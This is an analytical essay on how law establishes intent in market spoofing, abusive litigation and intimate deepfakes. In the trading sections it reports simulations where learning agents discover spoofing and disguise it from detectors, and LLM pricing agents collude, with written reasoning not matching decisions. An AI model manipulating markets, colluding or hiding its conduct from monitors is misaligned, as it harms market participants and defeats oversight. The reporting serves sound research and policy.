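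Goelman (2019), in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*, argued that the ruling would make manipulation harder to establish. He had previously run the CFTC's enforcement division, so he was hardly neutral, but he was probably right. The result is still easy to defend, because plenty of lawful trading is meant to move a price and Wilson was ready to honour his bids.

The two cases also support drafting rules around the intent to do something visible, such as cancelling an order. A rule against "intent to manipulate" requires the court to work out what manipulation is before it can decide whether anyone intended it.

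### Europe's test of misleading signals

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, defines manipulation mainly by an order's actual or likely effect on the market rather than by the trader's intent. Under Article 12, placing an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or if it secures a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The article specifically covers cancellations and high-frequency strategies. People who spread false information, however, are liable only if they knew or ought to have known that it was false.

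A regulator can apply this test to the order book above without a witness like Park, by showing that 600 contracts of apparent demand arrived, other people bought, and the demand then vanished. Coscia's history suggests how much easier this is. In 2013, two years before his American trial, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined him about $900,000 for his trading on the Intercontinental Exchange's London market. British law at the time had a similar effects test. The authority described the manipulation as deliberate but did not have to prove that to a jury.

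Purpose still matters under the European test. An order for 600 contracts signals that someone wants 600 contracts. That signal is false when the spoofer places the order and true when the market maker does, even if the same people rush to buy at $10.02 in both cases. To fine the spoofer and leave the market maker alone, a regulator has to decide whether the orders were genuine, but it can decide this from what the orders did, without proving what either trader intended.

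Honest trading also misleads people. Iceberg orders, for instance, show only a small part of a large order at a time so that others will underestimate its size. European exchanges offer them openly, and regulators do not treat them as manipulation, but a literal reading of "misleading signals" might include them.

The Regulation's main exception is narrow. A trader whose orders gave a misleading signal must establish both that there were legitimate reasons for them and that the orders followed an "accepted market practice", so a good reason alone is not enough. Under the consolidated text from the European Union (2024), a national authority must approve such a practice in advance, after considering matters such as its transparency and its effect on liquidity. The authority must review its approval at least every two years.

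Other parts of the rules reduce that risk. The European Union lists indicators of manipulation in an annex to the Regulation for investigators to consider, but adds that they are not necessarily manipulation in themselves. A later regulation gives examples of suspicious practices with a similar caveat. A separate 2014 directive requires member states to make serious manipulation a crime, but the requirement covers only intentional acts.

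An effects test is sensible for fines and trading bans, where a mistake costs money and the regulator may have thousands of orders to examine. It should not be enough for a prison sentence, because an honest market maker's orders can have the same effect as a spoofer's.

### Trading systems that learn to manipulate

Coscia told Park what he wanted, but a developer using reinforcement learning gives a program only a reward to maximise, such as trading profit. The program finds a strategy by trial and error, and that strategy may be manipulative even if the developer never thought of manipulation.

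*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated market in which researchers told a learning trader only to maximise its profit. The trader discovered spoofing as long as it could place and cancel orders. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises another simulation, in which Shearer and colleagues trained an agent to make a profit and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that contracts depend on.

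Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a related scheme, the pump-and-dump, in which a trader buys to push the price up and then sells at the higher price. They deliberately designed their simulated market so that a trade 20 times as large moved the price only about 1.35 times as far. Many small purchases could therefore raise the price much more than one big sale would lower it. The reinforcement learning agent traded over 21 steps and had to finish holding none of the asset. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last.

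The agent's strategy made money when volatility, the size of random price swings, was moderate. It also beat a rival method that used the correct equations for the market but had to estimate their parameters from limited data. At a realistic level of volatility, based on Microsoft's shares, neither the agent nor a strategy calculated with perfect knowledge of the market made a statistically significant profit.

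The agent discovered less than the headline result suggests, because the designers had already determined much of its strategy. Its reward formula made buying attractive at every step, and the rules forced the final sale. When the sign of the reward was reversed, the agent sold first. The experiment still shows that a learner can exploit a weakness without knowing the market's equations. The spoofing result is more worrying for regulators, because trading systems ordinarily have a simple profit target and permission to cancel orders.

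Learning systems can also be trained to hide what they do. *The Agentic Regulator* describes a model that learned to disguise spoofing as legitimate market making. But *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that Wang and Wellman (2020) found that spoofing becomes less effective as it adapts to evade improving detectors. An imperfect detector can therefore reduce the harm even when it catches nobody.

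### Collusion without an agreement

Learning agents may also keep prices high together. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered those prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI sellers in a simulated market with several buyers and sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Pressure from an authority figure increased the collusion, and regulatory oversight reduced it.

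However, high prices alone do not show collusion. In a cartel, each firm keeps its price up because it expects the others to punish a cut. Tran and Yu (2026) tested directly for that threat in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They made a copy of a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared its rival's reaction with the rival's behavior in the original market.

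Researchers trained a small language model against two kinds of scripted rival. One copied the model's last price, and the other undercut the model unless a price war stopped it. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both kinds of agent had similar prices and profits, charging about twice their cost and earning about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But agents trained against the copying rival did not respond to a 10% price cut, so cutting was profitable. Agents trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full and made it unprofitable, though only in four of nine training runs. Even in those runs, cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

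Reading what the models wrote would not have been enough to establish intent. Among nine language models that set prices without this training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, but some of the other models also wrote about them and never retaliated. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a similar mismatch in another study. The model whose written reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

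These were small, stylised markets, and few researchers have studied AI agents trading with each other in a live one. Even so, Tran and Yu's method has an obvious use against spoofing. An investigator could copy a trading program into a simulated exchange, have someone accept its large orders, and see whether it keeps the contracts or quickly tries to get rid of them. Investigators could have run this test on Coscia's software, though not on Coscia himself.

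### Whose intent should count

If a learning system starts to spoof, there may be no person who planned to cancel the orders. Tsaknaki and colleagues warn that such systems challenge rules built around human intent. Lawmakers could look to the person who ordered the strategy, the person who built the tool, the firm that runs it or the system itself.

The simplest approach is to keep looking for a human who intended to cancel the orders when they were placed. This works well when someone asks an AI model to write software like Coscia's, because that person's plan is the same whether Park or a machine writes the code. The Market Abuse Regulation also applies to individuals who take part in a firm's decision to trade. But if a firm asked its system only for profit and did not know how the system earned it, prosecutors under the American statute may have nobody to charge.

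Holding a programmer responsible for a customer's spoofing has already proved difficult. Jitesh Thakkar wrote trading software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. One feature kept moving an order to the back of the queue so that it was less likely to trade. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. A programmer can know that a feature would help a spoofer without intending to help anyone spoof, and an AI company with millions of customers is even further removed from what each customer intends.

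Others would make it easier to hold the firm that runs the system responsible. Yavar Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, proposed a sliding scale in which the less people supervise a system or can understand it, the less proof of intent the law should require to hold its users liable. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argued that AI systems lack human intentions and that the law should hold the people and companies using them to objective standards.

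The main objection to a strict rule is that it could unfairly punish a small firm for someone else's design, since a firm that buys a trading system may have no way to foresee what it will learn. That objection weakens as the experiments accumulate, because a firm that now trains a system on profit alone, lets it cancel orders freely and never checks its large orders has had plenty of warning. European rules already require firms to have controls that stop their trading systems from being used for market abuse, and a regulator can enforce that duty without proving intent.

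Treating the system itself as the wrongdoer would add little, because a fine does not deter a program and the firm could replace it and carry on. It is still useful to know what the system would do if someone accepted its orders. If a firm learns this and keeps the system running, it has made its own decision, and prosecutors again have a human state of mind to examine.

### What the exchange can see

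Under the Market Abuse Regulation, exchanges must look for manipulation and report suspicious orders and cancellations without delay. They are well placed to do this because they have records of every order on their own markets, including those that never traded, and can link orders to a user and compare that user with others. In Coscia's case, investigators started with the user identities he and his traders had used, gathered the matching orders, and asked firms on the other side of the trades to check their records for losses.

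An AI company that helped write the trading program would not have this information. It might not know whether the customer ever ran the program, which markets it traded on or how often its large orders went through. But it might have the customer's instructions, which the exchange lacks. A customer who asks for a decoy to pump the market has revealed the plan. Even without those words, a request to withdraw only the large orders when someone starts to accept them would warrant closer review. A more careful customer could ask for the order-placing code and the cancellation rule on different days, and each request would look like routine programming.

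Collusion is harder to detect from either position. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that no single firm's records can show whether trading agents are colluding. An exchange can compare the firms' orders but may not know what software produced them. The AI company may know that several competitors use the same model, which matters because the price-matching that Tran and Yu found arose when an agent interacted with a copy of itself.

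## Abusive litigation: a lawful filing with an improper aim

Lawfare here means bringing court cases or regulatory complaints to exhaust, silence or punish an opponent. Politicians also use the word loosely to accuse whoever is suing or prosecuting them, and the accusation alone is not evidence about the merits of a case.

Suppose a blogger writes that a builder bribed a planning officer. The builder asks an AI model to draft a defamation complaint alleging that the post is false and demanding $500,000. If he never paid a bribe, suing may be the only way to save his business. If he did, he may be counting on the blogger to run out of money before she can prove the bribery. The complaint can be identical in both cases. Wanting to silence her doesn't distinguish them either, because an innocent builder would also want her to stop.

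A lawsuit can run for years before anyone learns whether the claimant wanted to win it, whereas an exchange's records show a spoofer's plan within seconds.

### What American law asks about motive

| Rule | What must be wrong with the case | What must be wrong with the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful civil proceedings, often called malicious prosecution | It failed, and the person who brought it lacked probable cause | The purpose was improper and malicious |
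| Abuse of process | Nothing | The person used a legal procedure mainly for something it was not designed to do |
| Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure | The law or the facts do not support it, or the aim is improper | The purpose was improper, or the case lacked support |
| Sham-litigation test in antitrust law | No reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win | The person wanted to hurt a competitor through the process itself |

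Malicious prosecution helps the blogger only after she has paid for a defence and won. Abuse of process does not require her to win first. In the English case that established it, *Grainger v Hill* (1838), lenders had a shipowner arrested over a debt that was not yet due, and used the arrest to make him hand over the ship's register, without which he could not sail. The arrest was a lawful procedure for securing a debt, but the lenders used it to get the register. American courts usually look for a similar act beyond the filing itself. A builder who files his complaint and only hopes that the blogger goes broke is therefore unlikely to be liable for abuse of process.

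Rule 11 comes closest to a direct ban on bad motives. Anyone who signs a federal court filing certifies that its purpose is not improper, "such as to harass, cause unnecessary delay, or needlessly increase the cost of litigation". In practice, judges hesitate to punish someone for bringing a sound claim out of spite. In *Sussman v. Bank of Israel* (1995), the federal appeals court in New York refused to penalise a party for seeking justified relief merely because one of its purposes may have been improper.

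### Why the Supreme Court puts merit before motive

The sham-litigation test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993). A resort hotel rented videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. Columbia and seven other studios sued for copyright infringement and lost, because the courts did not consider a hotel room a public place. The hotel's owners argued that the lawsuit itself broke antitrust law, since the studios had brought it to suppress a competitor.

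People who petition the government, including its courts, are generally immune from antitrust liability unless the petition is a sham. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, set out a two-step test for sham lawsuits. A judge first asks whether the lawsuit was objectively baseless. The judge may consider motive only if it was, and then asks whether the suit concealed an attempt to harm a competitor through the litigation process rather than its outcome. The studios accused of bringing a sham copyright suit won at the first step. Their copyright argument had failed, but it was reasonable because another federal appeals court had sided with copyright owners over video rentals in private screening rooms.

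Thomas thought a purely subjective test would undermine the right to petition and give courts no "intelligible guidance". Considering intent only after the objective test also saves a great deal of work. The hotel's owners wanted to investigate the economics behind the copyright case, which could have meant asking whether Columbia cared about winning, whether the likely damages justified the expense and whether it had sued mainly for the side effects. Such an inquiry is slow and expensive, and a rich defendant could demand one to punish anybody who sued it.

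Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result and gave perhaps the best reason to distrust motive: "We may presume that every litigant intends harm to his adversary". If nearly all litigants are hostile, hostility does little to identify the abusive ones.

The test still lets some abuse through. Suppose a large construction firm sues a small rival with a 10% chance of winning $20,000, and the case will cost each side $100,000. The expected recovery is only $2,000, so the firm is almost certainly suing for some reason other than the judgment. But a 10% chance may well be enough to show that the claim is not baseless, and the judge would then never consider the firm's motive. Stevens similarly thought it could be unreasonable to bring a lawsuit just because some success, however insignificant, was likely.

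Thomas's order is right for antitrust cases, where a mistaken ruling could make someone pay triple damages for going to court, but it is less useful to a blogger who needs help before her savings run out.

### Laws against suits meant to silence people

Campaigners call a lawsuit of that kind a SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers claims against people who speak or act on matters of public interest. It treats proceedings as abusive if the claimant is not genuinely asserting a right, pursues unfounded claims and has the "main purpose" of preventing, restricting or penalising public participation. It then lists examples of evidence for that purpose:

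- a disproportionate or excessive claim
- several cases on similar matters by the claimant or associates
- intimidation, harassment or threats by the claimant or the claimant's representatives
- bad-faith tactics, such as delay, dropping a case late or choosing a court for its advantages to the claimant

A judge can observe most of this without knowing what the claimant was thinking, although "bad faith" still depends on state of mind. The introductory text says judges should also consider the claimant's past conduct, especially any history of legal intimidation.

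A partly founded claim may be abusive, for example if someone with a real but minor grievance demands a clearly excessive sum. But proceedings are not abusive if the claims are well founded, so a rich claimant with a good case can still sue out of spite.

The Directive's remedies reduce the need to determine the claimant's purpose early. A judge can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim at the start, and the claimant must substantiate the claim to avoid dismissal. If there are signs of abuse, the judge can also make the claimant provide security for the defendant's costs without ruling on the merits. A finding of abuse matters most for the later remedies, which include penalties and the defendant's full legal costs, and by then the judge has seen how the claimant behaved. The defendant can still ask for those remedies if the claimant withdraws the case.

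Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Of the 26 states it binds, only Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden had final measures by then, according to van Houtert and Pasqua (2026), in *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*. Hungary had not started. EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026) reports that in July the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 states, including Germany, Italy and Spain. Spain still had no law in November, according to El Plural's *La Directiva Europea anti-SLAPP que España no ha llegado a transponer* (2026).

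The Directive also excludes purely domestic disputes, in which both parties and everything else relevant are in the same country as the court. If the builder, the blogger and the planning officer all live in Rome, the Directive probably does not help the blogger. Italian campaigners complained that their government's October decree left nine cases in ten unprotected, according to OBCT's *SLAPP, il Governo recepisce la direttiva contro le azioni legali temerarie*. Austria's bill covers domestic suits, which Komarova (2026) welcomes in *Austria*. A parliamentary committee backed the bill on 2 December, according to APA-OTS's *Paket gegen SLAPP-Klagen* (2026).

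The UK wrote a narrower law that depends more heavily on intent. Section 195 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, fully in force in England and Wales since June 2025, applies only to speech about economic crime. It covers a claim only if the claimant's behaviour restrains the defendant's free speech or is meant to, and if the defendant spoke at least partly to serve the public interest in fighting such crime. The claimant must also have intended to cause harassment, expense or other harm "beyond that ordinarily encountered in the course of properly conducted litigation". This last condition addresses Stevens's point, because it requires an intent to cause more harm than lawsuits usually do.

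Judges may consider whether the claimant is spending more than the remedy is worth, broke rules on matters such as delay or settlement offers, or passed over a richer potential defendant. A builder who sues the blogger but not the newspaper that repeated her story would look suspicious. Even then, section 194 of the Act lets a judge strike out the claim only if the claimant also fails to show that it would probably succeed at trial.

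While the bill was before Parliament, the UK Anti-SLAPP Coalition (2023) warned that judges would be reluctant to make findings about a claimant's state of mind. It proposed asking whether the behaviour "can be reasonably understood as intended" to cause the harm. Parliament kept the subjective wording. The coalition's *Strategic Litigation Against Public Participation Bill* (2024) criticises a later private member's bill for copying it. The coalition's wording would change less than it seems to, since judges already have to infer intent from conduct, but it would spare them from having to rule on what a particular person actually wanted.

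The High Court's first major ruling on section 195 came in a libel case against Dan Neidle, a tax lawyer who had called for an investigation of the firm Arka Wealth. According to DAC Beachcroft, the court saw the test as fundamentally about how someone conducts litigation. Neidle could testify to his own purpose in publishing, and nobody challenged him, but a defendant cannot give that kind of evidence about a claimant's purpose.

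The court dismissed the libel claim. It also dismissed a claim of malicious falsehood, which required proof that the publisher acted with malice. CMS's *High court dismisses libel claim and delivers first ruling* explains that each fact offered as evidence had to be more consistent with malice than with innocence. In other words, each needed a likelihood ratio above 1.

California's 1992 statute handles this better by leaving out the claimant's purpose. The blogger has to show that the lawsuit arises from her speech on a public issue. The builder must then show that he will probably win, or the judge dismisses the case and he pays her legal fees. In *Equilon Enterprises v. Consumer Cause* (2002), the state's Supreme Court refused to require defendants to prove that the claimant intended to silence them. The statute makes it harder for an honest builder to sue, because he must produce evidence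 before he has had much chance to gather it. It also doesn't stop a strong claim brought for a bad reason.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

All these rules date from a time when a competent complaint was expensive to write. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people represented themselves in an average of 23,210 new US federal civil cases a year from 2005 to 2022, excluding prisoners' petitions. In the 2025 fiscal year the number was 41,490, and the share of all cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. The count for 2026 had reached 29,323 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

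Each case also creates more work. By mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) per court in their first six months than they did before AI. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, called the surge in AI-assisted filings "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.

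Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year through an AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes many complaints by lawyers, so the flagged share among self-represented people could be higher.

None of this proves that AI caused the increase. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to rising consumer debt as another possible cause and notes that self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. But the recent increase is much larger. It is concentrated in areas such as consumer credit and civil rights, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, while the number of patent cases barely changed.

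*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners' petitions as a comparison. Self-representation in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to those petitions, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. Since prisoners generally have little access to chatbots, AI probably explains much of the difference.

### Wrong filings and malicious ones

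Whether a filing is accurate doesn't establish whether it is malicious. Courts have mostly punished AI users for errors such as false citations, which a judge can check without examining the filer's intent. At least 24 self-represented litigants have had to pay fines or other monetary sanctions over their use of AI since mid-2023, according to TechRound's *AI Gave Everyone a Lawyer*. In March 2026, Judge Virginia Kendall fined one plaintiff $1,500 for citing cases that did not exist.

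Sanctions for citing invented cases probably catch careless people more often than malicious ones. Someone who wants to keep an opponent in court for years needs a complaint that the court won't dismiss at the first hearing, and invented cases make dismissal more likely.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked at who files the complaints that appear to be AI-written. The study scored self-represented complaints on features such as vocabulary and the evenness of sentence lengths, and compared those above a threshold with the rest:

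| Measure | Likely AI-written | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Share dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Share from first-time filers | 79.4% | 70.2% |

The last row is evidence that serial litigants do not file most AI-written complaints. "First-time" only means that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, but Shah and Levy's preliminary analysis of surnames also found that existing filers added little to the growth. They found that judges dismissed about 63% of the self-represented cases that ended within six months, compared with 60% before AI. A large increase in baseless suits meant to harass would probably have raised that figure more.

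Most of the growth therefore seems to come from ordinary people bringing the kinds of cases that self-represented people have always brought and usually lost. The figures cannot rule out malice in any one case, because someone who has never sued before can still use a first lawsuit to ruin a former business partner.

### What the drafter knows and what the court learns

An AI model drafting the builder's complaint has only part of the evidence the Directive lists, and some of the rest does not exist yet.

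| Sign of abuse | What a drafting assistant may know | What a court may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive claim | The sum, and whatever loss the client describes | Both sides' evidence of the loss |
| Several similar cases | Those drafted through the same account | Those in its own records, and others the defendant reports |
| Threats | Letters the client asked it to write | Letters the defendant kept |
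| Delay or late withdrawal | Nothing at the time of drafting | The full history of the case |

Some clients will reveal an improper aim in their requests. A request to choose the defendant who can least afford a lawyer, or to draft as many document demands as the rules allow, is better evidence of that aim than the complaint itself. Asking the builder why he is suing would achieve less, because he would say that the post is false whether or not his aim was improper.

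The assistant can judge a claim's merit more easily than the user's motive. It can tell the builder that he has missed the deadline for suing, or that the post is an opinion, not a statement of fact, and it can decline to write a claim that has no legal basis. This is roughly Thomas's first step, and the assistant can take it without accusing anyone. It still would not know whether the builder paid the bribe. AI companies' usage policies do not name abusive litigation, so they offer little guidance on such requests.

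Cheap drafting also weakens one of the best signs of a bad purpose, which is that the claimant spent far more on the lawsuit than it could recover. When a lawsuit cost $100,000 to bring, suing over $2,000 suggested an ulterior motive. If an AI model does most of the legal work and the federal filing fee is $405, an honest person might reasonably sue over the same $2,000. Judges will learn less from what the claimant spent and may have to look instead at the costs the lawsuit imposed on the defendant.

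A person's pattern of lawsuits should still be informative, as a stalker's pattern of conduct is. In California, a judge can declare someone a vexatious litigant if they have brought and lost at least five cases in seven years without a lawyer, not counting small claims. The judge can then require them to get permission before filing any new case. The judge counts losses and doesn't have to determine purpose, and anyone who uses AI to file baseless cases faster will reach the limit sooner. But the rule doesn't cover companies that pay lawyers to do the same thing, even though the Directive describes powerful claimants as the typical source of SLAPPs.

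Counting a party's past filings can also help clear it of abuse. In *USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council* (1994), a company accused a group of unions of filing a barrage of legal actions to pressure it. The federal appeals court in California asked whether the unions had filed the actions without regard to their merits. Fifteen of the 29 had succeeded, so the court ruled for the unions. An AI assistant asked to draft another action would not have known that record unless the client supplied it.

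## Intimate deepfakes: replacing motive with consent

In 2015 Parliament made it a crime in England and Wales to share a private sexual picture of someone without their consent in order to distress them. Over the next ten years lawmakers removed the need to prove intent to distress, first for people who share such pictures and then for people who make them with AI. Prosecutors now have to show that the person in the picture did not consent.

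### Whom the 2015 offence missed

Section 33 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* required "the intention of causing that individual distress". The government's notes to the Act add that a court could not find this intention merely because distress naturally followed. A man who sells pictures of his former girlfriend to a website may expect her to be horrified if she finds out, but he wants the money and would rather she never knew. He could plausibly say that he did not intend to distress her.

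The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, found many people like him. According to its report *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), people share such images as a joke, for money, for status, in exchange for other images, or for no clear reason. The offence did not cover sharing for sexual gratification either, although secretly filming someone for that reason was already a crime. It also excluded images that someone had altered to make them sexual, so deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos, fell outside it whatever the sharer's motive.

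The intent requirement also made cases harder to prove. Someone could admit to sharing a picture without consent and still escape prosecution because nobody could establish why they had shared it.

Police recorded at least 28,201 reports of the offence between April 2015 and December 2021, and only 6.2% led to a charge or a court summons, according to the Law Commission's impact assessment. The number of defendants fell from 294 in 2017 to 221 in 2021. Magistrates dismissed only five cases in 2021, so most complaints failed before a court considered intent. The figures do not show how many failed for lack of proof of motive.

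### A basic offence without a motive

The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced the 2015 offence on 31 January 2024. Under the new section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a person commits the basic offence by intentionally sharing an intimate image of someone who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they do. The image may be real or fake. More serious offences add an aim, and later Acts extended the approach to making images and supplying tools:

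| Conduct | State of mind, beyond meaning to do the act | Longest prison term | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image | No reasonable belief in consent | Six months | January 2024 |
| Sharing it to cause alarm, distress or humiliation | That aim | Two years | January 2024 |
| Sharing it for sexual gratification | That aim, and no reasonable belief in consent | Two years | January 2024 |
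| Threatening to share it | Intent to make the victim fear the threat, or recklessness about it | Two years | January 2024 |
| Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking someone for one | No reasonable belief in consent | Six months | February 2026 |
| Making or supplying a tool for such images | None, since the test is what a reasonable person would think the tool is for | Three years | June 2026 |

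The basic offence still has a mental element, but it is closer to negligence than to purpose. The man who sells the pictures is guilty even if he sincerely thinks his former girlfriend would not mind, unless that belief is reasonable. The court considers what he did to find out, and he could have found out by asking her.

If a jury doubts that the defendant wanted to humiliate the victim, it can still convict him of the basic offence. His motive now affects only how severely a court can punish him.

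Some researchers wanted the law to take more account of motive. *The impact of proposed intimate image abuse offences on domestic violence* supports a separate offence of sharing images to control or coerce a partner, because the abuser's aim is part of what traps the victim. The Commission did not include this offence in its final list. Parliament could still add it above the basic offence, which would continue to cover people with other motives.

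Purpose also remains as a defence. The Commission recommended excusing people who reasonably believe that sharing is necessary to investigate a crime, run a court case or provide medical treatment, and people who share in the public interest. It thought the accused should have to prove the excuse. The person who shared the image knows the reason and usually has the evidence for it, which helps make this burden fair. A doctor can produce the patient's file, for example, but a prosecutor would have struggled to prove the motive of the man selling pictures.

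### Making images and asking for them

Ministers nearly repeated the mistake of 2015 with deepfakes. A government amendment of 22 January 2025, in the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, would have punished people for creating a sexual deepfake only if they did so to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for someone's sexual gratification. That covered most of the likely motives, but prosecutors would have had to prove one of them. The maximum penalty would have been a fine.

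Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, had campaigned for an offence based on consent. The justice minister, Lord Ponsonby, conceded and promised that the new version would have "no additional intent element", according to the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* therefore makes it an offence to create a realistic fake intimate image of an adult without consent. A second offence covers asking for such an image, whether or not anyone makes it and wherever the person asked is. Both took effect on 6 February 2026. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiggin, attributes the timing to the controversy over Grok, which users had prompted to produce sexualised pictures of real people.

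The request offence may not cover a prompt that an AI model refuses, because the Act describes requests to "persons". If the model produces the picture, the user has created it and commits the creation offence. If the model refuses, the user has probably committed neither offence, since English law does not generally punish attempts at minor crimes of this kind. A man who asks a stranger on a forum for the same picture commits the request offence as soon as he posts the request.

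Under the Act, people who make or request an image can defend themselves by proving they had a reasonable excuse. The Independent reported that Ponsonby called this defence necessary to keep the offence proportionate. Baroness Cash, a free speech campaigner, had some sympathy with that argument but worried that ministers had drafted the defence too widely, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). Leaving the excuse undefined encourages defendants to reargue their motives. The government must review how the defence works and publish the results within two years of the offences taking effect.

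Parliament has since approved similar offences for taking intimate photographs and for copying pictures that someone sent to be viewed only briefly. The text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* shows that these offences had not taken effect by July 2026.

### Charges after the reform

If proof of motive had been the main obstacle, the share of cases leading to a charge should have risen after January 2024. Jones tested this in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, using figures that the domestic abuse charity Refuge obtained from 25 police forces. Recorded offences rose from 4,058 in the year to June 2022 to 5,151 in the year to June 2025. The number charged barely changed, from 236 to 233, so the charge rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%.

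The comparison is rough, because police recorded threats more fully after the reform and some recent cases may still lead to charges. But other obstacles clearly matter. These forces recorded 21,905 offences between July 2021 and February 2026. In 31% of them, police identified a suspect but the case ended without a charge because the victim withdrew or could not continue. Another 25% failed for lack of evidence, although police had identified a suspect and the victim supported the case. Refuge's staff described officers who were slow to seize suspects' phones, or who returned them with the images still there.

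Police in Cheshire charged suspects in 10.4% of cases, compared with 2.8% in Durham, under the same national law. The redrafting closed gaps in the law, but police practice probably has more influence on how many offenders reach court.

### The American mixture of intent, harm and consent

The United States took a different approach in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly published it without the consent of the person depicted. The deepfake must not show something that person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, or a matter of public concern. The accused must also have intended the publication to cause harm, or it must have caused harm. Harm includes psychological, financial and reputational harm.

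For a real picture, the Act's test is whether the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person shown expected privacy when the picture was taken or obtained. This test does not directly address whether the person consented to publication.

The harm alternative would cover the man who sells pictures for money if his former girlfriend finds out and suffers. If she never finds out, prosecutors may have to prove that he meant to harm her or caused some other damage, such as to her reputation. The English offence does not require harm. Ponsonby pointed out that courts had convicted people for photographing up women's skirts even when the women never knew.

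The American rules for pictures of minors rely more on intent. Prosecutors must prove that the publisher wanted to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Consent cannot separate innocent pictures from abusive ones, because a baby cannot agree to a bath photo and a child's agreement would not excuse a sexual picture. The Law Commission instead exempted the kinds of pictures of young children that families ordinarily share, such as bath photos. A court can apply that exemption without investigating what the parent was thinking.

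The American wording may also make it harder to convict someone when the victim is a minor. A teenager who posts a fake nude of an underage classmate "for a laugh" could deny having either forbidden aim, whereas proof of harm would be enough if the classmate were an adult. Separate laws on child sexual abuse material do not require such an aim, but they do not cover every nude picture.

The first conviction under the Act came in 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to both cyberstalking and publishing deepfakes. His harassment campaign, like most, left little doubt about his intent, so the case did not test whether harm alone is enough for a conviction.

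Removing intent exposes some sympathetic people to prosecution. Bethany Austin, an Illinois woman, found nude pictures that another woman had sent to Austin's fiancé. After he told his family that Austin was to blame for their break-up, she sent one of his relatives a letter with some of the pictures and messages attached. Prosecutors charged her under a state law that did not require intent to harm. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law 5–2 in 2019, treating it mainly as a privacy law. Austin had an understandable reason to write, but she could have described the affair without the pictures, and the other woman's privacy did not depend on Austin's motives.

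News reporting is a better reason for an exception. The Commission's example is a picture that is the only way to prove a story of substantial national interest. The American exception for matters of public concern serves a similar purpose, though judges may disagree about how much of a politician's private life it covers.

### Removal within 48 hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images on notice, and this part of the law makes the best use of consent. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It does not have to work out why someone posted the image. Platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission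 can seek penalties if they do not.

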